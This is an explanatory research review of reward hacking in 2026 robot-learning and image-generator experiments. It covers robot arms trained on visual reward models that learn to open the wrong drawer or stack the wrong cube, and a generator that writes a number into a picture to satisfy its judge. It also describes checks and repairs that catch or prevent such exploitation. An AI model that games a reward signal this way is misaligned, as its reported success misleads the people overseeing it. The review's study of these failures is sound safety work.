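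The accidental cases on simulated robots also had simpler solutions. Depth cues fixed the gripper problem, and negative rewards stopped the waving in front of the camera. A belief-based reward looks worth trying now for a robot that handles a few known objects and keeps readable records of them. But none of these experiments shows that a reward based on the internal state of a large neural network would work better than moving the arm out of view or adding a second camera.

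## What happens when robots are trained on rewards that judge camera images?

The policies in the last section raised their rewards by hiding an object or interfering with a sensor. A robot can also earn reward without doing either, by performing the instructed action on the wrong object when the reward program confuses it with the right one. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often training leads to this. They mostly used learned reward models, which identify the object named in an instruction only implicitly. The results show how misidentification can affect a trained policy, but they do not test reward programs that apply explicit rules to detections.

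### Two models that score robot videos

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for robots that handle objects. Robometer takes an instruction and eight frames of video, and estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. The team trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

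During training, Robometer also had to compare two recordings and choose the one that better matched the instruction. Some pairs contrasted a success with a failure, and others a normal video with one that ran partly backwards. A third kind contrasted the requested task with a different one, to teach the model that doing the wrong task earns no reward. On new recordings from three universities, Robometer chose correctly in 97.6 percent of the pairs that showed different tasks.

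RoboReward, a slightly older model from another team, scores a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Both models start from a general vision-language model that already connects words with pictures.

### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues used both models to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The arm succeeded if it opened that drawer at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above started partly open, and the team counted a wrong-object failure if the arm failed its task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator recorded every drawer's position, so the team knew the true outcome regardless of the reward model's score.

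The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1 percent. Each training run then used 5,040 episodes. As a control, the team ran the same training with a reward from the simulator, based on how far the middle drawer was open at the end.

| Reward | Runs | Change in successes (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
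|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Under Robometer, the success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, but the share of wrong-object failures also rose, from 14 to 25 percent. The team later added three runs with Robometer and three control runs with the simulator's reward, bringing each group to eight. Wrong-object failures increased more in every Robometer run than in any control run, which would be very unlikely by chance. Both groups had the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of episodes, so the difference must come from the reward.

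Liang and colleagues published a method for training robots without supervision. It subtracts one point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode when the success probability passes 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this threshold to recorded drawer episodes, and it accepted 73 percent of the successes and 89 percent of the wrong-object failures. It also accepted the failures sooner, after an average of 236 of 300 steps, compared with 295 for the successes. Because each step loses a point, a robot that opened the wrong drawer often lost fewer points before the episode ended.

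The team repeated the Robometer training with another cabinet layout and another starting policy. The success rate rose by 8.4 points, and the rate of wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, rose by 3.8. The team also compared each test episode before and after training and found that training had mostly changed episodes in which the robot originally accomplished nothing. Of these, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

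The policies behaved similarly on a real Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet. The team ran the starting policy and three policies from each type of training, without training them further on the robot.

| Policy | Trials | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 120 | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 21 | 29 |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 120 | 24 | 12 |

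The robots trained on Robometer failed by choosing the wrong drawer more often than they succeeded with the right one. The two kinds of training differed by 14 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25, so the size of the gap is uncertain. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the behaviour carries over to hardware, but not how often it would arise if the robot trained on real camera images.

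### Why the usual checks passed

Designers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. The drawer experiment passed both checks.

A common measure for the first check is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When every success is paired with every failure, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores give about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

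The starting policy's 512 test episodes contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer's AUROC for distinguishing successes from all failures was 0.850. It was 0.914 when only the other failures were counted, but 0.539, little better than chance, when only wrong-object failures were counted.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, because each failure appears in the same number of pairs. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

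AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures).

Here λ is 72/424, or 0.17, so the overall figure is

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Wrong-object failures were too rare to affect the overall AUROC much. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, reducing the first term to zero, the AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened in the experiment with the other layout. Across all the executions the team collected there, the AUROC was 0.813 against all failures but 0.372 against wrong-object failures. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

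Training increased these failures because Robometer scored them above the average for all executions. In the first layout, its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all executions together. The earlier calculation showed that, under a strong KL penalty, every outcome that scores above the starting average becomes more frequent, as both successes and wrong-object failures did.

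Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer could distinguish the drawers by rescoring 3,584 recorded executions under different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02, so the model was using the text. With "open the top drawer", executions that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer, averaged 0.60. Robometer identified the task as opening a drawer but did not identify which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward had the same weakness.

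This is compatible with Robometer's 97.6 percent on pairs of different tasks, because many of those tasks involve different actions or different-looking objects, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on harder examples, in which a robot does the same thing to another object in the same scene.

### When the wrong cube scores higher

In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either almost the same red or clearly blue. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position.

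Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position than to stacks made from the first, whichever cube the robot used. When the target was in the first position and a near-red decoy was in the second, correct stacks averaged 0.55 and wrong ones 0.67. Training on Robometer raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent, while training on the simulator's signal eliminated them.

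The team then swapped the two cubes. Correct stacks now averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, and the same training eliminated wrong-object stacks. In a third arrangement, the target was back in its first position, but the decoy was near-red in some episodes and blue in others. Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores. The policy mostly chose the same position whichever decoy was present, so the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for near-red, and wrong-object stacks disappeared again. Success rates reached 88 percent in the second arrangement and 84 percent in the third.

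All three arrangements used the same reward model, instruction and type of policy. The visual reward worked without measurable exploitation in two of them, but in the third it taught the robot to stack the wrong cube. A designer who tested only the swapped arrangement would have seen no sign of the problem.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned these observations into a check that a designer can run before training. The designer collects one set of executions from the starting policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other executions, training will probably make them more frequent.

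Which executions a wrong-object failure might replace depends on the policy. In the drawer task, it could replace any other execution, so the team compared its score with the average of all executions. In the stacking task, the policy mainly chose between the two cubes, so the team compared the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct ones.

The table gives the nine tests. "Put back" refers to a modified reward for which the team restored the other objects in the images.

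| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, other layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, Robometer, others put back | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
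| Cubes, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Cubes, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, target first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, target first, decoy put back | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

The team compared each result with training on the simulator's signal, which also ended at about 16 percent in the fifth row. By that standard, all nine predictions were correct. The team made all of them before training except the two for the plain Robometer tests on the drawers.

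The check predicted correctly in all nine tests, but the tests are not independent, because four share one drawer policy and layout and four of the stacking tests share one policy. The predictions also depend heavily on the choice of comparison. If the team had compared the cubes with the average of all executions, as they did for the drawers, the check would have predicted more wrong-object stacks in the seventh and eighth rows, where they in fact disappeared. A designer therefore has to know which behaviours the policy trades against each other, which may be hard to work out for a robot with many tasks.

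A larger set of runs tested the size of the predicted effects as well as their direction. In these runs, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which steered a frozen network. Across 26 combinations of run and decoy colour, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical order). In one drawer run where optimisation concentrated on the highest scores, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 test episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4, so anyone watching the success rate would have noticed.

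The outcome again depended on the reward model as well as the scene. With a clearly blue decoy, training with Robometer reduced wrong-object stacks in all five runs and added 31 to 41 successes out of 64. With the same decoy, wrong-object stacks became more frequent in four runs with LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction.

The check takes 120 to 512 executions, a small fraction of one training run. A simulator can label them automatically, and a person can label real-robot trials by watching the videos. In the starting policy's 120 trials on the Franka, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given the same warning there.

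However, the result applies only to the starting policy. In the first drawer test, the other failures scored about 0.18 on average. Suppose a better policy succeeded in 90 percent of episodes and failed in each of the two ways in 5 percent, with the same average score for each outcome. The overall average would be about 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer, so the check would no longer predict an increase. The check also covers only the failures that someone thought to label.

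### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues propose a repair that removes the credit for moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After an execution, a program returns the simulator to each of the eight frames. It puts every unnamed object back in its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same place but the drawer where it began.

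With this reward, the success rate for drawers rose by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points. Both changes were almost the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the arrangement of cubes where plain Robometer had failed, the success rate rose from 19 to 82 percent and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the Franka, three policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer instead of the right one in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for the plain Robometer policies. The two groups had about the same number of successes.

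Two controls narrow down the cause. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help. Three runs on the stacking task still ended with 91, 88 and 47 wrong-object stacks out of 128. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, failed because it withheld the reward for nearly all successes. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. After training with this rule, it succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes.

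The team also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". Because Robometer couldn't distinguish the drawers, the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes even more consistently. Stopping training early reduced these failures but also reduced successes, since both became more common throughout training.

The repair needs no labels for success and failure, but it needs a list of the objects the instruction names and a simulator that can restore each moment and move objects individually. A designer who has these could often write an explicit reward instead, as the team did for its controls. The repair is more useful where success is easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define in code. On a real robot, a program would have to edit the camera images, using a detector and a tracker to find the objects it should put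 back. Errors in either would again affect the reward.

Putting objects back can also hide damage. If a robot knocked over a vase while fetching a cup, the new images would show the vase standing. In the drawer experiment, the share of episodes in which the robot pulled the upper drawer further still rose by 4.7 percentage points. That share includes episodes in which it also opened the right drawer. A rule such as "never touch the vase" would need a separate penalty calculated from the original scene.

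Treating the simulator's measurement as the true outcome is reasonable for a drawer, because the drawer's position determines whether the task succeeded. For other tasks, an explicit rule can reward the wrong task even when every object is identified correctly. Li and colleagues' survey of programs that control robots cites an analysis of failed episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction did not mention or that contradicted it.

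The evidence for the check and the repair comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight full training runs per reward. The hardware trials cover only the drawers. In both tasks, the starting policy failed most of the time, and a wrong object that the policy could easily choose was within reach. The results show that a visual reward can hide this kind of failure, but they don't show how common this is in ordinary robot training.

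### Forty-five false successes on a real arm

Liang and colleagues trained a real robot arm as it practiced moving a bowl from a dish rack to a crowded table. They started with π0, a general-purpose robot policy, which succeeded 20 percent of the time. Over 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, a small network learned to steer π0. The reward model scored each attempt and determined when it ended, while a person only reset the scene.

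| Reward model | Correct reports of success | False reports of success | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

Only 12 percent of RoboReward's reports of success were correct. It often gave the highest score when the robot moved something other than the bowl, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate still rose from 20 to 55 percent, so here too a designer watching only that number would have seen an improvement. All 18 of Robometer's reports of success were correct, making it the clearest case of a visual reward working on real hardware without measured exploitation.

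The final success rates are based on only 20 trials per model, with 17 successes for one and 11 for the other. The comparison also comes from Robometer's own developers. But the difference in false reports is too large to attribute to chance, and it is consistent with what Luo and colleagues later found when they trained on RoboReward.

A longer task gave a similar result. The robot had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot and then put the lid on, and the reward model's output determined when the first stage was done. With Robometer, the success rate rose from 20 to 70 percent. With RoboReward, it stayed at 20 percent because the model often marked the first stage as done when the corn had landed near the pot, and the robot moved on to the lid. These false positives were errors about the corn's location, not its identity.

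Together, the two studies suggest that Robometer's reliability depends on how the objects differ. It made no false reports with a bowl among other household objects, and it gave low scores to stacks with a blue cube when the instruction specified a red one. It did badly when the right and wrong objects differed only in position or only by a slight shade of red.

### How well vision-language models judge the outcome

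In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested whether such mistakes are common among models that judge robots. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They did not test Robometer. The best balanced accuracy was the 0.77 mentioned earlier, where guessing would give 0.5.

One source contains 100 recordings based on successful demonstrations. The failures were made by altering the robot's movements so that it handled the wrong object or left the object in the wrong place. Another source contains assembly tasks in which success depends on small parts making contact.

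| Model | Average over sources | Wrong object or wrong place | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

RoboReward did little better than guessing on the second column, which is consistent with its results on the real arm. Guardian, a model built to detect robot failures, did best there, but its developers also created those recordings, and it did much worse on the other sources. Failure-detection models generally did worse than general-purpose ones, apart from the smallest. The test did not include the newest general-purpose models, which may well do better.

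False positives matter especially for training because policies can exploit them. Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma 4's written reasoning and found that it tended to default to success when the images were ambiguous. Longer reasoning did not eliminate this tendency.

Cropping each video to the area that decided the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points, but accuracy fell by 4 points on the recordings with wrong objects and places. The crop may have removed objects that the model needed for comparison. The drop could also be chance, because only 14 of the 100 verdicts changed, 5 for the better and 9 for the worse.

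### Perceived and true success on forty tasks

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on policies in training instead of on finished recordings. They trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, in four sets of simulated environments and on one real arm. A vision-language model was the only source of reward. For each task, they compared perceived success, based on the highest progress the model reported in an episode, with true success, based on the highest true reward the robot reached.

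With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as reward models, many policies ended with high perceived success and almost no true success. SOLE-R1, the team's own model, more often failed with both figures low. It correctly rated the task as not done, but its rewards were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Perceived success uses the highest value in each episode, so one brief error can raise it, and the measure may overstate how much reward a policy collected from the reward model's mistakes. RoboReward is missing from this comparison because it doesn't score every step.

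The team also watched 100 episodes and sorted the failures by their main cause. In 42 percent of failures with GPT-5 and 38 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, the main cause was that the model reported a success that the images contradicted. The figure was 9 percent with SOLE-R1. The general models sometimes judged that the robot had lifted an object when the gripper was only hiding it, or that the gripper was holding an object when it was only nearby. These errors show that policies exploit visual mistakes, but they are mostly about an object's state, so they are weaker evidence about confusing one object with another.

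SOLE-R1 was also the most useful reward. Robots trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, including opening windows and pulling levers, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robometer produced almost no learning outside one group of simulated tasks. In the bowl experiment, training with Robometer had started from a policy that already succeeded one time in five, whereas a robot that moves at random may hardly ever do anything that earns a useful score.

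Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 to write a description of what has changed since the last step and then estimate progress. Its training videos included failures, which the team made by inserting random movements into simulated demonstrations. When they left out these failures and used only good demonstrations and reversed video, policies exploited the model much more often, for instance by hovering near the target or hiding the failure from the camera. Removing the written descriptions made the rewards flatter, and more robots failed to learn.

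## What happens when image generators are trained to satisfy object detectors?

In most of the robot experiments, a learned reward model scored the images, so researchers couldn't check which object it had identified as the correct one. Image generators allow a more direct test of rewards that apply explicit rules to an object detector's output. A typical training prompt names objects and their positions, such as "a photo of a cup left of a vase", and a short program checks whether the detections match. The test needs no robot or tracker, and researchers can score more than 100,000 images in one study.

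The generator is the policy, and it controls every pixel that the detector receives. A robot can change its detector's input by covering a lens or moving objects, but a generator could in principle draw any pattern that triggers a detection. In practice, measuring the true reward requires asking people what they see in the images.

### A number written into the picture

An early case involved a vision-language model instead of a detector. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used LLaVA to describe each generated picture, and rewarded the generator according to how closely the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles below the text "sixx ttutttas".

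Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent this, so they looked through the training run and picked the last version of the generator from before its pictures deteriorated. LLaVA and the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, are both long out of date, and the case is now mostly of historical interest. Writing "six" would also fail to fool a detector that only counts turtles, because the word adds no turtles to the count.

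### How GenEval turns detections into a reward

Ghosh and colleagues built GenEval to compare image generators, but it has since also become a training reward. Its 553 prompts are templates filled in with the names of 80 everyday kinds of object. They test six skills: drawing one object, drawing two, counting (from two to four), colours, positions, and giving two objects different colours. GenEval's detector learned the same 80 classes from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs.

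To check a colour, the program crops the picture to the object's box and paints everything outside the object's mask grey. It then uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to find the colour name that fits best. This can go wrong for objects with holes, because the mask may include whatever is visible through them.

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examine generators that other researchers trained on a graded version of these checks. If the prompt asks for c objects of one kind and the detector finds ĉ, the credit is

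1 − |c − ĉ|/c.

When three cups are requested and five are detected, the formula gives 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Detecting one cup would also give 1/3, and detecting seven would give −1/3. Because the formula uses the detected number, a picture with four cups gets full credit if the detector merges two of them into one box, and a picture with three cups gets only 1/3 if the detector draws five boxes.

The reward is the average of the credits for counts, colours and positions. A correct position adds one credit of 1. When the position is wrong, the code records two credits, a 0 and a 1, so the penalty is milder than one would expect. The table applies this to "a cup left of a vase". Its last two columns give the share of pictures at each level for all 100 position prompts, before and after training.

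| Picture, according to the detector | Credits | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cup, to the left of one vase | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| One cup and one vase, wrongly arranged | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| One object missing or doubled | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| Two or more counting errors | – | 0 or less | 21.7% | 0.5% |

### From 51 to 91 percent

The training method, Flow-GRPO, dates from 2025. For each prompt, the generator draws 24 pictures from different random noise. The program scores them all, and training makes pictures that score above the group's average more likely. Training starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and includes a KL penalty.

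Zhang and Liu had the original and the trained generator draw 32 pictures for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, none of which had appeared in training. They counted a picture as correct only if the detector found exactly the requested number of each object and every other check passed. Under this strict rule, the share of correct pictures rose from 51 to 91 percent. Under GenEval's official rule, which allows extra objects except in counting prompts, it rose from 64 to 94 percent.

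| Skill | Original generator | Trained generator | Original pictures needed to match one trained picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 |
| Positions | 16% | 94% | more than 128 |
| Two coloured objects | 37% | 79% | 8 |

The same detector set the reward and produced these figures, and no people checked the pictures. The figures therefore measure perceived reward. They show that training on the rule worked, but any detector error that the generator learned to exploit would count as a success.

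The last column compares training with a method that needs no training, in which the original generator draws several pictures and the detector picks the best. For counting, eight pictures from the original generator are about as likely to include one that the detector accepts as a single picture from the trained generator. Picking from eight pictures recovers 90 percent of the gain from training on the five skills other than positions. On those skills, training mostly increased how often the generator drew pictures it could already draw. This comparison doesn't test the detector either, because picking the highest-scoring picture also favours pictures that the detector wrongly accepts.

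Results on position prompts improved in a different way. The original generator failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 of the 100 position prompts, but the trained one succeeded on those same prompts 93 percent of the time. For "a dog right of a tie", the original generator usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures, but never in the requested arrangement. The trained generator drew the dog and the tie apart from each other on a plain background.

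The generator can learn about an arrangement from a group of 24 pictures only if at least one of them has it right. If a prompt produces a correct picture 1 percent of the time, 79 percent of its groups contain no correct picture (0.99²⁴). Zhang and Liu therefore think the generator learned how to arrange objects from easier prompts and applied this to harder ones.

They looked for such transfer by training their own generator on position prompts that left out 20 kinds of object. After 78,000 pictures, its success rate rose from 17 to 53 percent for objects in the training prompts, and from 17 to 40 percent for prompts in which both objects had been left out. This was a single, much smaller training run, but it suggests that the generator learned something more general than which pictures to draw for particular prompts.

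### The purple bear

When asked for "a purple bear", the original generator drew a purple toy. The detector has separate classes for "bear" and "teddy bear", and it classified the toy as a "teddy bear", so all 128 pictures failed. When Zhang and Liu scored the sampled pictures against "teddy bear" instead, every one passed.

Whether the detector made an error depends on what "bear" means. Many people would accept a toy, and for them these are false negatives. Under the detector's list of classes, a toy is not a bear, but the person who wrote the prompt may never have seen that list.

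The generator trained with a KL penalty kept drawing the toy. A second version, trained without the penalty, drew an animal, and the detector accepted all of its pictures. The table shows how many pictures out of 32 the detector accepted.

| Prompt | Original | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| A brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| A white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
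| A cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| A black kite and a green bear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the generator satisfied the detector on "a brown orange" by drawing a dried slice. It also got worse on some prompts that had improved with the penalty. It scored more than 10 percentage points below the original generator on ten prompts, compared with one prompt with the penalty. Every picture had the same pale background, and different random noise produced nearly identical compositions.

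The average scores don't show these differences. Under the strict rule, the version with the penalty scored 91 percent and the version without it scored 92 percent, but their success rates differed by more than 10 points on 117 of the 553 prompts. A designer who chose by the average would pick the version without the penalty.

Even with the penalty, pictures for the same prompt became about a third more alike. Removing the failed pictures from the comparison hardly changed this, so the correct pictures had also grown more similar. The rule doesn't reward variety, so perfect detection would not have prevented this loss of variety. The detector may also explain some of the plainness, since two objects well apart on a pale background are easy to detect and count. The cup robot's reward similarly favored keeping its cups from touching.

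### Training on Grounding DINO

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on one reward at a time. One reward came from the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO, and they used other judges to evaluate the generator trained on it.

The detector's reward rose steadily, while scores from models that predict human preference, beauty and image quality fell. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the middle. Many had faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Similar faults appeared with every other reward tested, including one for human preference, so the detector was not their only cause.

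To find out why training didn't remove the faults, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt and containing one sound picture and one faulty one. Grounding DINO's reward was higher for the sound picture in 46 pairs, higher for the faulty one in 13, and equal in 143. The detector still identifies a tennis racket with a bent frame as a tennis racket, so the rule didn't reward the generator for drawing the frame straight. In most of these cases the detector had identified the objects correctly, but the rule left out something that people care about.

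The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, is a second reward. A vision-language model receives the picture and a question about whether it contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of the two answers. A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward favoured the sound picture in 161 of the 202 pairs and the faulty one in 39, with two ties.

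Hong and colleagues then tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. WISE does not use Grounding DINO or ArtifactReward for scoring.

| Reward used in training | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 |

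Adding ArtifactReward helped most with realism. When added to Jiang and colleagues' mixture of a detector and several learned models, it also raised the overall score from 0.392 to 0.404, though the beauty score fell. ArtifactReward is also a learned model, and it ranked the faulty picture higher in about one pair in five, so longer training might exploit its mistakes too.

In the second row, training on the detector alone improved all three scores. This conflicts with the drop in beauty and quality scores during training, which came from different judges and different prompts. At least on WISE, the generator improved on scores from a judge other than its own detector.

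### Videos of robots that fail

Some generators produce video of what a robot would do next. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained such generators on two learned reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. Neither reward model applies an explicit rule to detections, but their errors resemble those of the detector rewards.

Four kinds of flawed clip received high scores. In some, blur or an obstruction hid a physical fault. In others, the robot hardly moved, the background had lost most of its detail, or objects broke the laws of physics. A clip meant to show a robot separating two cans scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, even though an obstruction hid part of the action. It scored only 0.35 for agreement with the instruction. Averaging the two scores would let high visual quality offset failure at the task.

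In a separate test, the team scored 60 clips in which the robot had failed or the outcome was not visible. Both reward models gave every clip a positive score. However, training of this kind compares clips with one another, so a failure that scores 0.2 still counts against the generator if the successes score 0.8. The result is also limited because software, not people, labeled the clips. The team reports that rewards barely rose during training, so the flawed clips show what the reward models tolerate but are weak evidence that training made such clips more common.

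### People and the detector drift apart

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2023 comparison of GenEval's verdicts with human judgements, using eight generators released over three years. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 judgements. The table shows five of the generators and omits results from the longer, rewritten prompts that the team also tried.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Difference |
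|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | +3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | +7.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | +17.7 |

The detector has become too strict for newer generators. In its training photographs, dining tables mostly appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When the generator Bagel drew a dining table in another style, the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, and the program reported that there was no table. The position check also tends to reject correct pictures of, for example, a suitcase under a table, because the objects' bounding boxes overlap. These errors are large enough to change the ranking. GenEval puts Qwen-Image six points ahead of Gemini, while people put Gemini slightly ahead.

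*EPIC* (2026), which describes a way to steer generators without training them, reports similar evidence. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of its pictures that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 correct. This audit covered only rejected pictures, so it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

*SANEval* (2026) reports a worse result for GenEval, whose scores had practically no correlation with human ratings (−0.03) across 500 pictures. But two fifths of those pictures tested shape or texture, which GenEval does not check. The best method in the comparison reached only 0.22, or 0.10 with unrounded average ratings. These results provide little evidence about how well GenEval counts objects such as cups.

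Kamath and colleagues built a successor with 800 harder prompts. It replaces the detector with a vision-language model that answers one question about each object, attribute and relation. The best generator they tested got everything in the prompt right in 35.8 percent of its pictures. This kind of judge can also become less reliable as generators change. When the team asked three vision-language models a single question about the whole prompt, each model's answers matched human judgments less closely on generators released after it. Asking about each element separately reduced this decline.

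### How much of the gain is real?

Kamath and colleagues did not audit the Flow-GRPO generator, but their results affect how to interpret its score. If the detector rejects many correct pictures, a generator can raise its score by drawing the same things in a style the detector recognises, even though people would see no improvement in accuracy.

The audit allows a rough estimate of the true gain. People scored two close relatives of the original generator 5 to 7 points higher than GenEval did. If the same holds for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its true score before training was about 70 percent instead of 64. If people would agree with every picture the detector accepts from the trained generator, the true score after training is 94 percent and the gain is 24 points instead of 30. If people would reject one in twenty of those pictures, the true score is about 89 percent and the gain is 19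 points. The gain would disappear if people rejected about a quarter of them.

That many errors would be surprising, because no one has reported that the trained generator learned to draw nonsense that the detector accepts. Its known oddities are plain backgrounds, repeated layouts and dried orange slices, but its images mostly contain the requested objects. The position score rose from 23 to 96 percent under the official rule, far more than the audit's errors could explain. Most of the gain is therefore probably real, and the improvement in positions almost certainly is.

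There is little independent evidence for this. People and GPT-5.5 audited generators other than the Flow-GRPO one, and mainly found correct pictures that the detector had rejected. Training rewards the opposite error, in which the detector accepts an incorrect picture. The WISE scores, which come from a judge other than the detector, did improve, but for a different generator and detector.

People could check the Flow-GRPO generator directly by judging its pictures from before and after training. With three people per picture and one picture per prompt, as in Kamath and colleagues' audit, this would take only 3,318 judgements, a seventh of the number collected in that audit.

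## Which safeguards work, and where do they stop working?

People could audit an image generator once, but they couldn't judge every picture or robot movement during training. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of judging robots and compares them on availability and credibility. Availability depends on the resources a verdict requires, how early it arrives and how often a program can request one. Credibility is how much a high score reveals about the task.

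A person's verdict is closest to what the task requires, but it is slow and expensive to get. Explicit rules are easy to run and repeatable once a program has the objects' locations, but on real hardware, getting those locations takes a perception module. Learned reward models can score every frame, but their accuracy depends on their training data. A policy's confidence in its own actions is very easy to read, but it describes the policy rather than the task. Wan and colleagues found that across these four groups, the more available a signal is, the less credible it is.

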